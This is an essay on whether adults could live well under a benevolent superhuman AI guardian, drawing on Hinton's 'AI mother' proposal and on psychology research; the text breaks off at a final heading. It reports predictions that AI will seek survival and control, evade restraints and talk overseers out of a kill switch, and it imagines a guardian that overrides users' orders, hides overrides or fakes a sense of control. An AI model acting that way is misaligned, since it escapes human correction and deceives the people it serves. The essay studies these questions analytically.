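# Can Adults Psychologically Accept Benevolent Guardianship from a Superior Agent?

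## The question and its terms

A guardian looks after someone's interests and can make decisions for them. Parents do this for their children, and courts appoint guardians for some adults who cannot manage their own affairs. Most other adults make their own decisions and are free to ignore advice. Advanced AI might become a guardian for everyone. It would be a superior agent, meaning one that predicts and plans better than the person it serves in the matters it decides. It would work for that person's good and sometimes overrule them. Could adults accept such an arrangement and live well under it? This question about human psychology has become practical because one of the best-known AI scientists has proposed something similar.

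### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on artificial neural networks, presented the idea at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, on August 12, 2025. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. His reasoning starts from a prediction, reported by Egan for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Hinton thinks attempts to keep such systems submissive will fail, because the systems will be much smarter than people and will find ways around any restraint. He looked for cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and the only one he found was a baby controlling its mother.

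In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton explains that evolution did a great deal to let a baby control its mother. She cannot bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to the child, and she genuinely cares about it. An AI built this way could rewrite its code to remove its concern for people, but Hinton expects it would not want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts turned off. If one such system went rogue, he would rely on the others to restrain it. He concedes that he does not know how engineers would build such systems.

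Hinton contrasts the mother with a picture he attributes to technology executives, in which the human is a boss who takes the credit for the work of a brilliant AI executive assistant. In the version Pery quotes in *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology “Motherly Instincts”*, he says, "An assistant is someone you can fire. You can't fire your mother, thankfully." He is asking for much more than kinder machines, since people could not dismiss a guardian of this sort, and he counts that in its favor.

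The word "control" is ambiguous here. A baby controls its mother in the sense that its crying moves her to act, but it does not choose its bedtime, food or doctor. An adult in the baby's place would have someone reliably attending to their needs but would no longer have the last word on how. Hinton's argument is mostly about survival, and he says little about how adults would react to such an arrangement. But BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that one of his slides at a 2026 conference in Toronto described an AI that wants humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential." By Hinton's own standard, the proposal would fail if adults under a guardian turned out miserable or passive, even if everybody survived.

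### The replies

The metaphor has many critics. Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that mothers often learn their attachment to an infant over time, so there may be no ready-made instinct for engineers to copy. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the idea sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural to women. She also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that a simulation guarantees nothing once incentives change. Pery argues that companies will not build caring machines as long as the market rewards engagement and speed, and he wants the law to impose duties of loyalty and care on companies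 instead.

If these critics are right, a benevolent AI guardian will be hard to get. That is a serious problem for Hinton, but it leaves open what living with one would be like.

Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of AI research and a longtime friend of Hinton's, comes closer to that. In Egan's report she asks for AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency," and she says that nobody should ask a person to give up their dignity and that no person should choose to. Li seems to think that a person's willingness to live as the baby would not make the arrangement acceptable. Her claim is about what people ought to accept, so no finding about what they can accept would refute it. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and now heads the alignment startup Softmax, prefers a collaborative relationship between humans and AI in which neither is the infant.

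OpenAI's leaders have opposed this view most firmly. In early November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" (Free Press Journal, *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*, 2026). Two weeks later he told the New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea." According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he added that people in Silicon Valley are increasingly considering or advocating this, so Hinton is apparently not alone. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a joint statement. Its central commitment is that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build a version that takes the future out of human hands (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can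 get*, 2026). They want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie or who would enforce it.

A benevolent AI would not satisfy Altman and Brockman. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." Hinton too thinks that people cannot control something much smarter than they are, and BetaKit notes that he has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. But he regards more powerful AI as inevitable and asks what would make it safe to live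 with, whereas Altman and Brockman want to limit AI's capability to what people can control.

Both sides are talking mainly about control by humanity as a whole, which differs from each person's control over their own life. A country could keep its AI systems firmly under elected government and still vote to have them manage every citizen's diet and savings. Conversely, an AI could set the course of the world economy and leave individuals free to eat and spend as they like. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mentions "individual agency" and "humanity's control over its own future" in one sentence, as if they came together, but either can exist without the other. Nearly all the evidence concerns individuals whose choices someone else has limited, so it only weakly supports conclusions about humanity's collective choices.

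### Paternalism and three kinds of wish

Paternalism means limiting or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Philosophers divide it into soft and hard. Suppose a dinner guest reaches for a slice of cake and the host moves the plate away. If the guest has a nut allergy and does not know that the cake contains walnuts, the host's paternalism is soft, because the guest's choice was uninformed. It would also be soft if his choice were involuntary, for example because he was sleepwalking. But if he has diabetes, knows what is in the cake and what it will do to his blood sugar, and wants it anyway, the host's paternalism is hard, because she has overridden an informed and voluntary choice.

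Soft paternalism is much easier to defend, since the host is arguably helping the guest do what he already wants, which is to eat dessert and not end up in the hospital. But what counts as soft paternalism depends on how much the overrider knows. A superior agent will nearly always know something relevant that the person does not, such as what the guest's blood sugar will probably be at midnight or whether he will regret the dessert the next morning. If any gap in knowledge makes a choice uninformed, a superior agent could overrule practically every human choice in the name of soft paternalism.

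One way to stop this slide is to ask whether informing the person would be enough. The host can tell the guest about the walnuts and put the plate back. If the guest still reaches for the cake, anything further the host does to stop them is hard paternalism. This test works well in the walnut case, but less well when the agent's reasons are too long or too strange for the person to follow, which is the situation that Altman and Brockman worry about.

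An agent that wants to serve someone must also decide which of their wishes to serve. Suppose Ruth, a widow of 68, tells her AI system to put her house up for sale. Her *stated wish*, what she says she wants, is to sell. But she has canceled three viewings and just planted fruit trees, and most widows with similar records stayed where they were, so the system concludes that she wants to keep the house and go on living there. This is an *inferred wish*, which an observer works out from a person's behavior, history or similarity to other people. Her *extrapolated wish* is what she would want if she were better informed or had reflected for longer. If Ruth knew the price of the new roof and had grieved for another year, she might let the house to tenants and rent a flat near her daughter.

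So there are three wishes and three different things to do on Monday morning. The inferred wish is a claim about Ruth as she is now, and she can dispute it, though she may be wrong about herself and the system may be wrong about her. The extrapolated wish belongs to a Ruth who does not exist yet and perhaps never will. Nobody can ask her. (Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, rests on wishes of this kind.)

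Acting on an inferred wish is not always paternalistic. If the system finds a good roofer before Ruth has thought of it, it has not limited her choices. But if she tells it to sell the house and it quietly keeps the house off the market, it has overridden her, which is paternalistic even if the system was acting on what it thought she really wanted.

### Four meanings of "accept"

Asking whether adults would accept a guardian can mean several things. Suppose Tomas, aged 45, has an AI system that manages his money, and it stops him from putting his savings into a friend's restaurant. He thinks the system is wrong, but an appeal takes weeks, so he drops the matter. This is *compliance*, going along with a decision whatever one thinks of it. It is not *endorsement*, which means judging, at the time, that the decision or the arrangement is right. Two years later the restaurant has closed, and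 Tomas says he is glad the system stopped him. This is *later endorsement*, judging afterwards that an intervention one opposed was right.

By then, though, Tomas has stopped opening his bank statements. He could not draw up a budget if the system went down, and he has lost some interest in making plans. He complies with the system and endorses it, but he is not *flourishing*, which means staying well, motivated and capable under the arrangement over time. His sister Irena lives under the same system, but she contests every block, hides cash from it and considers the arrangement an insult. She is also healthy, busy and by now extremely good with money, so she flourishes without complying or endorsing. A person can also endorse a rule without complying with it, as when someone sincerely believes in a diet but breaks it.

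The distinctions matter because studies measure different outcomes, and a good result on one does not establish a good result on the others. A log of how often users follow an app's suggestions measures compliance and little else. Asking patients after they leave the hospital about treatment they had refused measures later endorsement. Learning much about flourishing requires following people's health, mood and skills for months or years.

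Later endorsement needs particular care because the guardian has had time to influence the opinions of the person who once objected, even though that person's agreement looks like the best possible vindication. Hinton tells Zhao that a kill switch would be useless because a much smarter AI would talk the person in charge out of using it. A system that persuasive could presumably also talk people into being grateful.

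### Why the evidence is by analogy

Nobody has studied people living under a guardian that is both superhuman and reliably benevolent, because no such guardian exists. Researchers have studied people in partly similar situations: laboratory subjects who lose a choice, residents of care homes, adults under legal guardianship or involuntary treatment, people who willingly defer to doctors, employers or God, and users of present AI systems. Psychologists also have general theories, including ones about what happens to people when their actions stop feeling like their own (self-determination theory), when they lose a freedom (reactance), or when nothing they do makes a difference (learned helplessness). This work is informative, but none of it tests such guardianship directly. Some of the differences could lead us to overestimate how well adults would accept it, and others to underestimate it.

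Human guardians make mistakes, so a resident who resents a nurse's decision may resent losing the decision or may have noticed that the nurse is wrong. A study that records only the resentment doesn't separate these reasons. People might still resent losing decisions to a guardian that was hardly ever wrong, but they would rarely have mistakes to resent. To that extent, studies of human guardians probably overstate how much people would resist a better one.

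Human guardians also have interests of their own. A son who controls his mother's money may expect to inherit it, and a care home saves on staff when its residents keep to a timetable. Current AI systems have the same problem because the companies that sell them have their own interests. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, Hinton told Rogelberg (2026) that, for the owners, short-term profits drive the research. Some of the distrust that researchers record is therefore well founded, and it might fade under a guardian with nothing to gain. It might also persist, because people would have to rely on the guardian's own word that it had nothing to gain.

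Evidence from willing deference may well make Hinton's AI mother look easier to live with than she would be, because people could not leave or replace her. Patients can change doctors, employees can resign, believers can leave a church, and a court that imposed a legal guardianship can often end it. People may defer as calmly as they do in these cases because they know they could stop.

Many people in the studies were ill, old or confined when someone else began to decide for them. Frail people may suffer more from losing control than a healthy 40-year-old would, or they may mind it less because they know they need help. The people studied had also usually been singled out. When a court appoints a guardian for one man, it tells him and his neighbors that he cannot cope and they can. If everyone had the same guardian, that humiliation would disappear, but no one would have a neighbor who still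 managed alone and could show them how.

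## What psychological theories predict

Suppose Tomas tells his AI system to invest $60,000 of his savings in a friend's restaurant, and the system cancels the order later that day. Several psychological theories bear on how he will take the news and on how years of being overruled will affect him. Psychologists developed these theories to explain things like schoolwork, health warnings and charity, so their relevance here depends on whether the mechanisms they describe would still operate if the guardian were wise and kind.

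### Self-determination theory

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, psychologists at the University of Rochester, hold that people have three innate psychological needs. Competence is the need to be effective, relatedness is the need for close ties with others, and autonomy is the need to feel that one endorses one's own actions. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they liken these needs to a plant's need for water. They argue that people deprived of any one of the three will do worse, even if they don't consciously value it and the other two are amply met. So a guardian that loved someone and made them rich could still harm them by leaving them no autonomy.

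In self-determination theory, people can rely on others and remain autonomous as long as they endorse what they are doing. The theory therefore doesn't rule out living well under a guardian. Whether someone follows a rule autonomously depends on their reason for following it, and Deci and Ryan arrange the possible reasons from the most controlled to the most autonomous.

Suppose Tomas never again tries to buy into a restaurant. Under *external regulation*, he holds back because the system would only block him. Under *introjected regulation*, he has absorbed the pressure and would feel guilty or stupid if he tried. Under *identified regulation*, he accepts that protecting his retirement is worth doing. Under *integrated regulation*, he has also fitted that aim together with his other values, such as loyalty to his friend, whose books he now keeps on Sundays. (He might also stop forming intentions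 about money at all, which Deci and Ryan call amotivation.)

Self-determination theory predicts that adults who comply equally with a guardian would still differ in well-being, depending on why they comply. Deci and Ryan cite a 1993 study of Christians that is consistent with this. Those who prayed and went to church out of guilt or pressure tended to have worse mental health, while those who valued these practices tended to have better mental health. How much they practiced their religion made no difference. This is only a correlation, and perhaps healthier people find better reasons for what they do.

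A 1994 experiment by Deci and three colleagues suggests what moves people along the scale. They gave participants a dull task and varied whether the instructions explained its purpose, acknowledged that it was boring, and emphasized choice. Then they left the participants free to continue or stop. When the instructions included at least two of these supports, the people who kept going tended to value the task and feel free while doing it. With one or none, the people who kept going enjoyed it less and felt less free, as if they were forcing themselves.

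Tomas's system can easily explain the restaurant's finances and acknowledge that he wanted to help a friend. But Deci and Ryan think people fully adopt a rule only if they can understand the reason for it and are free to think it over and even modify it. If the system's reasons are too complex for Tomas to understand, he can't fully adopt its rules. He might still endorse a general policy of trusting the system, as people trust a surgeon, because he can check its record without following its reasoning.

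Relying on a guardian is also different from being overruled by it. Tomas endorsed the order he gave that morning, and the system stopped him from carrying it out. If he had previously asked it to block any investment over $20,000, the block would have carried out another of his decisions, and he could plausibly experience it as his own. If he had never agreed to such a rule, an explanation could at most persuade him to accept the block afterwards. On this theory, then, acceptance depends heavily on whether the ward chose the arrangement and still agrees with it.

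Guardianship can also frustrate the needs for competence and relatedness. Praise increases people's interest in an activity only if they feel responsible for having done it well, and Tomas is not responsible for his healthy bank balance. A warm guardian might satisfy his need for relatedness, but warmth can also be used to control people. Deci and Ryan describe a study in which older adolescents whose parents made love conditional on obedience felt compelled to behave well, but also felt less loved and more resentful. An AI mother who became colder toward her ward whenever he disagreed would presumably have the same effect.

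Deci and Ryan add that people deprived of autonomy often adapt and stop looking for it, whereas hungry people look harder for food. In their view, this adaptation harms even people who say they value it. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. If contented wards may be suffering without knowing it, researchers have to look for harm in other measures, such as health, persistence or skill.

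### Is the need for autonomy Western?

Some cultural psychologists, among them Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama, regard autonomy as a value of individualist Western societies. On their view, a guardian that would stifle an American might suit someone who grew up expecting elders to make the important decisions. Deci, Ryan and their followers reply that this view confuses autonomy with independence. In their terms, a son who lets his father choose his career because he believes in doing so is autonomous, even though he depends on his father.

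*Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (Chirkov et al., 2003) tested this reply with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. In all four countries, people who followed their culture's practices from conviction rather than under pressure tended to have higher well-being. But participants had internalized "horizontal" practices, which treat people as equals, more fully than "vertical" ones, which rank them. Guardianship by a superior agent would be extremely vertical. If the pattern carries over, people could in principle endorse such guardianship but would find it harder to endorse than cooperation between equals.

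Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, mostly support a universal need for autonomy, though they disagree about how much culture matters. *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2017) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, with 12,906 participants. The correlation between autonomy and well-being was 0.46, which is fairly strong for psychology, and did not differ significantly between the two regions. *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth* (Vite, Patall and Chen, 2024) pooled 90 reports on schoolchildren and found that autonomy was more strongly associated with well-being in East Asia than in the United States, Canada or northern Europe, the opposite of what the critics would expect. However, its link with symptoms such as depression and burnout was stronger in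 the United States and Canada.

One explanation that Vite and colleagues consider is that autonomy, like food, may benefit people more where they usually have little of it. This scarcity hypothesis also implies that each new frustration hurts less when frustration is routine. People who had lived under a guardian for decades might therefore mind any single refusal less than Tomas does, and value their few remaining decisions more.

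These studies make it unlikely that only Westerners need to feel that their actions are their own, but culture may still affect which arrangements people can endorse. The pooled studies did not compare people who endorse a superior's authority with people who answer to nobody, which is the most relevant comparison for a guardian. The schoolchildren already live under guardians, yet some feel more autonomous than others, and those who do tend to have higher well-being.

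### Reactance

Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who lose a freedom, or see it threatened, become motivated to restore it. He called this motivation reactance. It might lead Tomas to slip his friend some cash, urge his sister to invest in his place, or decide that the system has poor judgment. He will probably also find the restaurant more attractive than he did that morning.

Good intentions do not prevent reactance. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a favor can arouse it if the recipient feels pressed to return the favor. Reactance is stronger when the threat is more severe and when people notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Words like "must" and "should" provoke more of it than "perhaps." Brehm also expected reactance to grow with the share of a person's freedoms under threat, but few researchers have tested this, and the results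 conflict. The question matters here because a guardian with authority over money, health and work would threaten many freedoms at once.

People can only miss a freedom they know about and feel able to exercise. This weakens Hinton's comparison with a baby, who has never chosen a doctor or an investment and so has no freedom to defend. Tomas has made his own decisions for more than 20 years. The theory therefore predicts that the first generation under a guardian would resist most, and that people raised under one might hardly react.

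In a 2021 study by Rosenberg and Siegel, a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand, while people who felt uncertain reacted no differently to controlling and supportive messages. A guardian that relieved the people in its care of every worry might therefore make them quicker to resent it.

Researchers usually measure reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts, especially arguments against the message. They ask people how irritated they feel and have them list or rate their thoughts. This works reasonably well for health campaigns, but with a guardian the score would mix resentment at losing the choice with disagreement with what the guardian chose. To separate the two, a study would have to vary the quality of the guardian's decisions and measure how much anger remains when the decisions are excellent.

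Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, treat reactance as ordinary goal-seeking and suggest offering people another way to get what they wanted. If Tomas mainly wanted to help his friend, the system could propose a $5,000 loan. If he wanted to own a business, it could find him a safer one. This should work less well if he mainly wanted to make up his own mind. Schumpe and Leander also discuss Brehm's later theory that motivation rises as a goal gets harder and collapses once the goal looks impossible. So a guardian nobody could defy might arouse less reactance than one people could sometimes get around.

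### Learned helplessness

If people stop resisting a guardian only because they have given up, that is hardly reassuring. In the 1960s Martin Seligman, Steven Maier and Bruce Overmier found that dogs given electric shocks they could not stop often failed to escape later shocks, even when escape was easy. Dogs that had received the same shocks but could turn them off did not have this problem. The researchers concluded that the harm came from learning that nothing the dogs did made any difference.

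Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, make this precise. Let O be an outcome and R something a person might do. The outcome is independent of R if

P(O | R) = P(O | not R),

that is, if it is just as likely whether the person does R or not. If the equation holds for everything the person might do, the outcome is uncontrollable. If it fails for even one action, the person has some control.

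The definition applies whether O is good or bad. Suppose that, without the system, Tomas has a 90 percent chance of a comfortable retirement if he invests carefully and a 40 percent chance if he doesn't. The difference of 50 points reflects his control. Now suppose the system cancels his reckless orders and makes up for his careless ones, so that his chance is 99 percent whatever he does. He is better off than when he invested carefully on his own, but the difference is now zero, so his retirement is uncontrollable in the same sense as the dogs' shocks. A guardian that always secured the good outcome would also satisfy the equation, with both sides equal to 1.

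Tomas might then become helpless. Maier and Seligman describe three effects of uncontrollable events: individuals stop trying, have trouble noticing when their actions do work, and become distressed. Their evidence mostly concerns unpleasant events such as shocks and loud noise, so the distress may not carry over to someone whose life keeps going well. The loss of initiative seems more likely to carry over, since they attribute it to learning that actions don't affect outcomes. Tomas could also become incompetent without being unhappy, because his bad financial ideas will never cost him money and he will no longer find out which ones are bad.

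The equation also suggests how a guardian could leave Tomas some control. It applies to one outcome at a time, so he could have no influence over his pension and plenty over his friendships, cooking and work. The guardian could also make its decisions depend on what he says. Let O be an order going through and R be Tomas arguing for it. If a good argument sometimes gets an order reinstated, P(O | R) and P(O | not R) differ again. But a guardian that reliably knows better will rarely have reason to change its mind, and Tomas gains no control from appeals that never succeed.

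### From anger to giving up

Reactance theory predicts that adults will resist a guardian's control, while helplessness theory predicts that they will give up. Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm combined the two theories in 1975. They proposed that people who expect to control an outcome and find they can't will at first get angry and try harder. If they keep failing, they stop expecting control and become helpless. People who never expected control can become helpless without getting angry first. The more the outcome matters, the stronger both reactions should be.

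This could explain why Tomas loses interest in his money while his sister Irena, under the same system, does not. He sees no practical way to get a decision changed. She knows from hiding cash that she can still get her way sometimes, so she stays angry and keeps trying. It also means that a fall in complaints is poor evidence that people have accepted a guardian. A better test would be to give them back a decision and see whether they make it. People who endorse the arrangement should still act when they can affect the outcome, while people who have become helpless often won't.

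However, Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982), in *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, call the evidence for such a sequence of stages "far from clear-cut" and suspect that people often go back and forth. They also doubt that passive people have necessarily given up on control. When people cannot change the world to suit themselves (primary control), they may change themselves to suit the world (secondary control). One way to do this is to identify with someone powerful and share in their success, which they call vicarious control. Tomas might begin to say "we had a good year" about returns that the system earned. He would look as passive as a helpless man but feel quite different. Rothbaum and colleagues think that people adapt best when they combine both kinds of control, so even then Tomas should have something he can change.

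### When help hurts

Besides losing a choice, Tomas has received help, which can also hurt. Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna argued in 1982 that help can support people, by showing that somebody cares and by solving their problem, or threaten them, by implying that they are inferior and dependent. When help feels threatening, people dislike it and avoid asking for more, but the threat can also spur them to manage on their own. The message that the system has saved Tomas from a mistake shows him that it is looking out for him, but also implies that he can't judge a restaurant himself.

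Help may sting less when it comes from something vastly cleverer than the recipient. Fisher and Nadler (1974), in *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient on Recipient's Reactions*, found that help from a similar person lowered the recipient's self-esteem, whereas help from a dissimilar person raised it. People presumably measure themselves against those who resemble them, and few feel humiliated that a calculator is better at arithmetic. Tomas might therefore mind the system's advice less than the same advice from Irena.

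But *Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help* (1976), published by the same researchers two years later, found that people who received help from a donor with ample resources thought less well of themselves than people who had such a donor but received no help. Help from a donor with few resources made people think better of themselves. An AI guardian would be very unlike its ward and very rich in resources, so the two experiments give opposite predictions. Neither experiment tested help from anything like a superhuman machine or involved overruling anybody.

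In the 1976 experiment, people whose self-image suffered when they were helped also tended to do more for themselves afterwards, while those who felt flattered by the help did less. If that generalizes, a guardian tactful enough never to hurt anyone's pride could make people content but dependent, while a less tactful one might keep them more self-reliant.

The kind of help matters too. *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (Nadler, 2002) contrasts *dependency-oriented* help, which hands over a complete solution (canceling the order), with *autonomy-oriented* help, which gives people the tools to solve the problem themselves (teaching Tomas to read a restaurant's accounts). Nadler predicts that when two groups have unequal status, the lower group will accept dependency-oriented help if it sees the inequality as legitimate and stable, and will resist if it doesn't. He had no direct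 test of this at the time. Applied to people and AI, the prediction suggests that a guardian's superiority could make dependence on it easier to accept, provided people thought the superiority was real, permanent and deserved. They would then also be accepting their own inferiority, which is close to what Fei-Fei Li thinks nobody should be asked to do.

### Why people might welcome a protector

Other theories predict more acceptance. According to system justification theory, people want to believe that the arrangements they live under are fair, so they find reasons to approve of them. This seems to contradict reactance theory, but Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) argue in *Response to restrictive policies* that the reaction depends on what people focus on. Their participants generally approved of restrictive policies and played down the freedom they had lost. They turned against a policy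 only when the researchers had them focus their full attention on what it restricted.

Tomas may well be furious if his system announces "order canceled," but he may approve if it lists the canceled order on page four of a monthly summary of how it has protected his savings. A guardian that wants approval therefore has a reason to overrule people discreetly, and approval won that way would be very weak evidence that the arrangement is good for them.

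Compensatory control theory, which Aaron Kay and colleagues put forward in 2008, holds that people need to see the world as orderly. When they feel they have little control over their own lives, they compensate by believing more strongly in something powerful that does have control, such as God or the government. A man who has just lost his job, for example, may be glad that somebody competent is managing his savings. The theory also suggests a feedback loop in which a guardian reduces its wards' control over their lives, so they want a powerful protector more and become more attached to the guardian. Their support could keep growing for years even if their lives did not improve or got worse.

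### Where the predictions agree and conflict

The theories agree more about how a guardian should behave than about how people would feel about it.

| Question | Predictions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Are good intentions and good results enough? | No, according to self-determination, reactance and helplessness theory. Compensatory control theory predicts that people may welcome a protector, not that they will do well under it. | Broad |
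| Does it help to leave people some real decisions? | Yes. They support autonomy, keep some outcomes controllable and give people practice. | Broad |
| Should the guardian make it obvious that it has overruled someone? | Self-determination theory favors giving reasons and acknowledging feelings. Reactance and system justification theory predict more approval if people barely notice. | Conflict |
| Is it better if nobody can defy the guardian? | Anger should fade and approval may rise, but Wortman and Brehm's model predicts helplessness. | Conflict |
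| Does it help if the guardian is vastly superior? | It may spare people a painful comparison, or it may make them feel smaller. It also makes the guardian's reasons harder to understand and endorse. | Conflict |
| What does it mean if people stop objecting? | They may endorse the arrangement, share vicariously in the guardian's power, or have given up. | Conflict |

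## Laboratory experiments on losing control or choice

If Tomas grows listless after a few years under his AI system, he may miss controlling his money, or he may just regret never owning part of a restaurant. We can rarely separate these explanations in ordinary life, because people who lose control of something usually get different results as well. An experimenter can separate them by giving two individuals exactly the same results but letting only one control them.

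### Shocks with and without control

In 1967, Seligman and Maier ran one of the dog experiments behind the theory of learned helplessness. Two older students in their laboratory had discovered the dogs' helplessness by accident. Seligman and Maier suspected that lack of control caused it, and tested this with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the *escape* group lay in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the *yoked* group received shocks that started and stopped at the same moments as those of a partner in the escape group, but nothing it did affected them. The third group received no shocks.

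A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box divided by a barrier, where it could end a shock by jumping to the other side. The escape dogs and the unshocked dogs soon learned to jump, but six of the eight yoked dogs never did. Maier and Seligman report that such a dog typically ran around for about 30 seconds, then lay down and whined until the shock stopped by itself. It was physically able to jump, and often bounded across when the experimenters opened a door on the far side at the end of a session.

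The escape dogs and yoked dogs had received identical shocks, so the difference must have come from control. In a way, each escape dog was an excellent guardian to its yoked partner, because it ended the partner's shocks at the same moment as its own. The partner still ended up worse off. But unlike the yoked dog, Tomas would know that someone was looking after him.

A third of the roughly 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969 behaved normally afterwards. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' earlier lives explained the difference, since dogs that had first learned to escape shocks did not become helpless when they later received inescapable ones. They called this protection immunization. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) notes that the passivity lasted only two or three days, which the original theory had trouble explaining.

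### Noise, buttons and anagrams

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, ran human versions of learned helplessness experiments with 96 students, each paid $2. Some students heard 45 bursts of a loud tone and could stop each burst by pressing a button four times. Yoked students heard the same bursts, but their button did nothing. Other students tried to work out which feature of a pattern, such as a square border, the experimenter had picked as correct. Some of them got a puzzle with no answer, and the experimenter called their guesses right or wrong according to a fixed list.

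All the students then did a task they could master. They had to either discover that sliding a knob would stop a tone or unscramble 20 anagrams that followed the same pattern. Students who had lacked control generally did worse, even when the new task was quite different from the first. For example, students who had been unable to stop the noise solved fewer anagrams.

In one of the four combinations, three unsolvable puzzles did not significantly affect how well students solved the anagrams, so Hiroto and Seligman tried four puzzles with another 24 students and found the effect. This part of the evidence is weak because each group had only eight students, and researchers who adjust a procedure until it works will sometimes succeed by luck. The students also denied having tried less hard after losing control, which does not fit well with the idea that they had given up.

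Another group of students, more relevant to guardianship, heard the same noise and could not stop it, but the experimenter had asked them just to sit and listen. They did not become helpless. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) explain in *Learned Helplessness in Humans* that these students never tried to stop the noise and so never learned that trying was useless. They also cite an experiment by Glass and Singer in which people had a panic button that would end the noise, but the experimenters discouraged them from pressing it ("I'd rather you didn't, but it's up to you"). These participants left the button alone and did not become helpless either.

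A guardian could use both findings. It could take over matters that people have never tried to manage, or it could give Tomas an override and hope he rarely uses it. But the override would protect him only while he believed it worked. If he pressed it and the system canceled his order anyway, he would be in the same position as the yoked students.

Abramson and colleagues also argued that whether helplessness spreads from one part of life to others depends on how people explain their lack of control. A *global* explanation, such as "I'm stupid," leads them to expect failure elsewhere, while a *specific* one, such as "that test was unfair," does not. A *stable* explanation leads them to expect failure next year too, and an *internal* one, in which the cause is something about themselves, lowers their self-esteem.

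An experiment by Roth and Kubal fits this account. Students failed at a task and then took part in what they thought was an unrelated experiment. Those who had heard that the first task predicted college grades did badly on the second, while those who had heard it was merely an experiment in learning did better.

Tomas can explain his lack of control over his investments by the fact that the system handles them. That explanation is stable but specific to money, so it shouldn't stop him from trying new things in his cooking or his friendships. If the system also overruled him about his health, his job and his holidays, he would need a more general explanation. He would still have no reason to think himself stupid, since nobody else could outthink the system either. On this theory, he would therefore keep his self-esteem but show less initiative.

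### The theory reversed

In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged adversity and that control prevents it, reversing their original theory that animals start out active and learn to be passive. Baratta and colleagues explain that prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which make an animal passive and fearful whether or not it has learned anything. But the animal can learn that it has control. If part of its prefrontal cortex detects that an action ends the shock, that region quiets the brainstem cells.

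Researchers tested this in rats that could end a shock to the tail by turning a wheel. When they switched off the relevant part of the cortex, the rats turned the wheel as well as before, but afterwards they were as helpless as rats that had never had control. When the researchers activated the same region in rats whose wheels did nothing, those rats later escaped shocks well. The benefit therefore came from the brain's signal of control, and a false signal worked as well as a true one. If human brains work the same way, a guardian might protect people with a convincing illusion of control, at least until they saw through it.

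The revision makes a benevolent guardian look less dangerous in one respect. If prolonged adversity causes helplessness, a guardian that prevents most adversity also greatly reduces Tomas's need for control as a protection against it. Under the original theory, losing control could make him helpless even if his life always went well.

But a person under guardianship might then cope badly with any adversity the guardian failed to prevent. Male rats that could control a shock were less affected when another rat defeated them a week later, and control in adolescence still helped in adulthood. Activating the cortex without any shock gave no such lasting protection, so the rats apparently had to register control while something unpleasant was happening. If people also become resilient by dealing with unpleasant things themselves, a guardian that deals with everything for them would leave them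 less resilient.

Most of this work used male rats. Having control did not protect females, although they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. They seem to have learned it as a habit, using a different brain circuit. Nobody knows whether men and women differ in this way, and it would be rash to treat the rat results as a general law about losing control.

There is some evidence that people recover once they have control again. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021), participants who had repeatedly heard an unpleasant tone that they could not prevent made less effort to avoid it when a new cue announced it. They began avoiding it again in a new setting where they had control. But Seligman, Maier and a colleague had to drag some helpless dogs across the box repeatedly before the dogs would cross by themselves. An adult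 who regained control of a decision after ten years under a guardian might likewise need somebody to push him to make it.

### Good things that nobody earned

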